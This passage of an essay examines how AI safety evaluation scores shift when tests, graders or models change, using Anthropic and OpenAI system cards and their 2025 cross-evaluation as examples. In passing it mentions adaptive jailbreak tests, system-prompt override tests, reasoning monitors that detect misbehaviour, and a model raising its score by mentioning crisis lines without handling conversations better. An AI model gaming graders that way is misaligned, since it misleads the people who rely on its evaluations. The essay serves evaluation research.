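A silent update is harder to notice, because the model keeps its old name. Before using the old model as a baseline, the tester should rerun it on the old suite with the old grader and compare the results with the stored ones, prompt by prompt. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the old model or the service around it has changed. Running the updated model on the new suite then shows whether the new model is safer than what users have today, but not whether it is safer than the old model was at launch.

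In December 2025, Anthropic published a score of 70% for Claude Opus 4.5 on a test of whether a model can change course in the middle of a conversation about suicide or self-harm. It later corrected the post, explaining that the figure came from an earlier version of Opus 4.5. Testers can avoid such mix-ups by recording the exact version identifier with every result.

Without stored answers, anchors or a bridge, the only honest option is to start a new series and make no claim about how the pass rate changed. Official statistics agencies mark a "break in series" when they redefine a measure such as unemployment, and developers could do the same in system cards.

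### Two scores for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's system cards contain a real case like the worked example. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 gave harmless responses to 98.43% of requests that clearly broke its usage policy, with a margin of 0.30 points. In August, Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 reported 97.27% for Claude Opus 4, with a margin of 0.43 points. The older model's recorded failure rate had risen by about three quarters, from 1.57% to 2.73%.

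Between the May and August tests, Anthropic replaced a small share of the prompts, added new policy areas, and switched from several languages to English only. The drop of 1.16 points is more than twice the combined margin of error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The published figures don't show how much of the drop came from each change, and an update to the model or the grader could also have contributed.

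Because Anthropic reran Opus 4, readers can compare it with Opus 4.1 on the updated test:

| Comparison | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Change in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models in the August card | 97.27% | 98.76% | Down 55% |
| Each model's launch score | 98.43% | 98.76% | Down 21% |
| Launch score with extra safeguards for Opus 4 | 98.76% | 98.76% | None |

The last row uses a second result from the May card, for which Anthropic reran the biology prompts with additional safeguards against help with dangerous weapons. The safeguards blocked all the harmful responses to those prompts. A reader who used that result would conclude that the two models were equally safe. The August results are the right ones to compare, although they cover only English requests.

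Anthropic took the same approach with an automated audit, in which one language model plays out scenarios with the model under test and another scores the conversations. Because Anthropic had updated the audit since May, it produced 1,160 new conversations with each of three models, including Opus 4. Anthropic considers the differences between models meaningful, but warns against relying on the absolute scores because they depend heavily on the choice of scenarios.

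### Stricter graders for conversations about self-harm

Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview responded appropriately in 94% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6. It had updated the graders to check whether the model referred people in crisis to help and how it handled its role as an AI. The 30-point gap would mean little if Anthropic had used the new graders only for the new model.

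Anthropic appears to have rescored Opus 4.6. Its earlier card, from February 2026, reported 82% for that model on its tests of this type, with a margin of error of 11 points, so the 64% must come from a new run or new grading. If the updated graders scored both models, the 30-point gain is the fair comparison; using the launch score would give a gain of only 12 points. The 18-point drop for Opus 4.6 fits a stricter standard, but it is also about as large as the combined margin of error for two independent runs, so chance may explain part of it.

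Part of the gain may be limited to the behaviors the new graders check. Anthropic flagged these concerns in its card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and may have addressed them before it tested Mythos Preview. A model that learned to mention a crisis line more reliably would score higher with these graders, even if it handled the rest of the conversation no better.

Published scores on this topic rose from 82% to 94%, then fell to between 54% and 69% for all the models in the July 2026 card. Anthropic had warned in February against reading such changes as a trend in safety. It described its conversation tests as tools for comparing models at a given time rather than static benchmarks. It also advised against comparing topics with each other, because each test case has its own grading rubric and may be harder or easier than others.

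Conversation tests can change even if the written scenarios stay the same. Anthropic's policy experts write a specification for each case, and a Claude model plays the user. In conversations printed in the February card, that model was Claude Opus 4.1. If Anthropic replaced it with a more persistent or persuasive model, the model under test could fail more often. A tester who reruns an old model to compare it with a new one should therefore use the same simulated user for both.

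### Later cards

The July and September 2026 cards are easier to link because both include Claude Opus 5. In September, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Opus 5's harmless response rate without a system prompt was 96.34% in both cards. A fresh run would rarely match an old one to the second decimal place, so Anthropic probably reused the July result. That is reasonable if neither the prompts nor the grader changed, but a developer that reuses a score should say so and name the version of the test.

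Reused scores are harder to interpret when the test changes often. Anthropic says in the September card that it routinely updates its evaluations, but readers can't tell which of its figures those updates affected. Printing the version number of the suite and grader next to each score would solve this with almost no effort.

### Replaced tests at OpenAI

Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its test of resistance to adversarial prompts, which was based on the public benchmark StrongREJECT. In the new test, simulated attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns, and the score reflects the model's worst case. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on the new test and found a large improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and a smaller one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

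Those results support comparisons among the three models, but they can't be used to convert old StrongREJECT scores into new ones. If GPT-5.1 and an earlier model had both been run on the old test, GPT-5.1 could link the earlier model to the new results. Resisting a fixed set of prompts and resisting an attacker who adapts may be different abilities, though. A model could improve greatly at one and barely at the other, and adding the old-test and new-test differences would then be misleading.

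OpenAI likewise ran both new and older models on an improved version of a test that checks whether a model asks for confirmation before taking risky actions on a computer. But its figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models, so a gap between a model's launch score and its score in a later card may also reflect an update to the model.

For example, GPT-5.5 has a published score of 96.3% on a test where GPT-5.4 scored 99.8%. Allowing for rounding, its recorded failure rate is 15 to 25 times as high. This is a serious regression on those prompts if OpenAI ran both models on the same version of the test, but if the 99.8% came from an easier version, GPT-5.5 could be just as good as GPT-5.4.

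Dropping a test can also change an average. In an April 2026 update to the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5 on two tests of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning. After reading examples, OpenAI concluded that much of the decline may have come from a mismatch between the monitor and the grader, and decided to leave both tests out of future cards until it had improved them. That may well be justified, but removing two weak results raises GPT-5.4's average. In later cards, OpenAI should therefore recalculate all older models' averages on the remaining tests before comparing them with a new model's.

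### Comparing models from different developers

Comparing rates published by different developers raises all of these problems at once. Developers use different prompts, graders, policies, run settings and counting rules, and they rarely test the same model. For example, Anthropic reports a harmless response rate of 99.64% for Claude Opus 4.6, while OpenAI reports two harassment results for GPT-5.4, an estimated 99.95% in ordinary traffic and 79.0% on hard prompts. GPT-5.4 would rank ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on the traffic estimate and far behind it on the hard prompts, but neither ranking is evidence about which model is safer.

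An outside tester can run both models on one suite with one grader, as MLCommons does, but the test conditions may still differ. Ghosh and colleagues note that developers can add safeguards to models that testers reach through an online service, while an open model often needs its recommended filters installed separately. If the open model is tested without those filters, the test compares a model alone with a commercial product that includes safeguards.

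In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on both companies' models. Within each test, the models faced the same prompts or starting scenarios and the same grader, which made the results easier to compare. Both companies also relaxed some of the external filters that would have blocked the tests. OpenAI nevertheless wrote that it was not aiming for exact comparisons, because it knew its own models better and had different access to them.

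OpenAI tested whether models obey the system prompt when a user's messages conflict with it. Human testers had found effective conversations by working with particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed the same user messages to Claude. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better than OpenAI's o3, but they may have weaknesses that the testers had not looked for. Preliminary work by PRISM Eval, which Ghosh and colleagues describe, makes this more plausible. It found that across three AI systems, methods that worked against one were often less effective against the others.

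In the StrongREJECT-based test, OpenAI found that its automatic grader tended to misjudge answers that redirected the user instead of bluntly refusing. These errors affected every model but were more common for Claude, so the measured rates were not comparable even though the same grader scored every model.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and two of its own in long simulated conversations. One Claude model conducted the conversations and another scored them, without being shown the name of the model under test, except in the rare cases when that model identified itself. The conversations began from about 250 scenarios but developed differently with each model. Anthropic considers clear differences between models informative but does not consider the absolute scores meaningful, because they depend heavily on which behaviours this fairly arbitrary set of scenarios probed.

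The two halves of the exercise can't be combined into one table either, because OpenAI usually tested Claude with extended reasoning on, while Anthropic tested it with extended reasoning off. This setting can affect safety results, as Claude did better without reasoning on one of OpenAI's tests of adversarial prompts. Both companies also tested the models through developer APIs, so their results don't describe ChatGPT or the Claude app, which can add instructions and filters.

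Findings are most convincing when they go against a test's likely bias. Anthropic built its own scenarios and used Claude to run and grade the conversations, yet it found that o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better on most measures. A bias in favour of Claude can't explain that result. Claude's narrow lead on OpenAI's system-prompt test is weaker evidence, because the testers had chosen conversations that succeeded against OpenAI's models.
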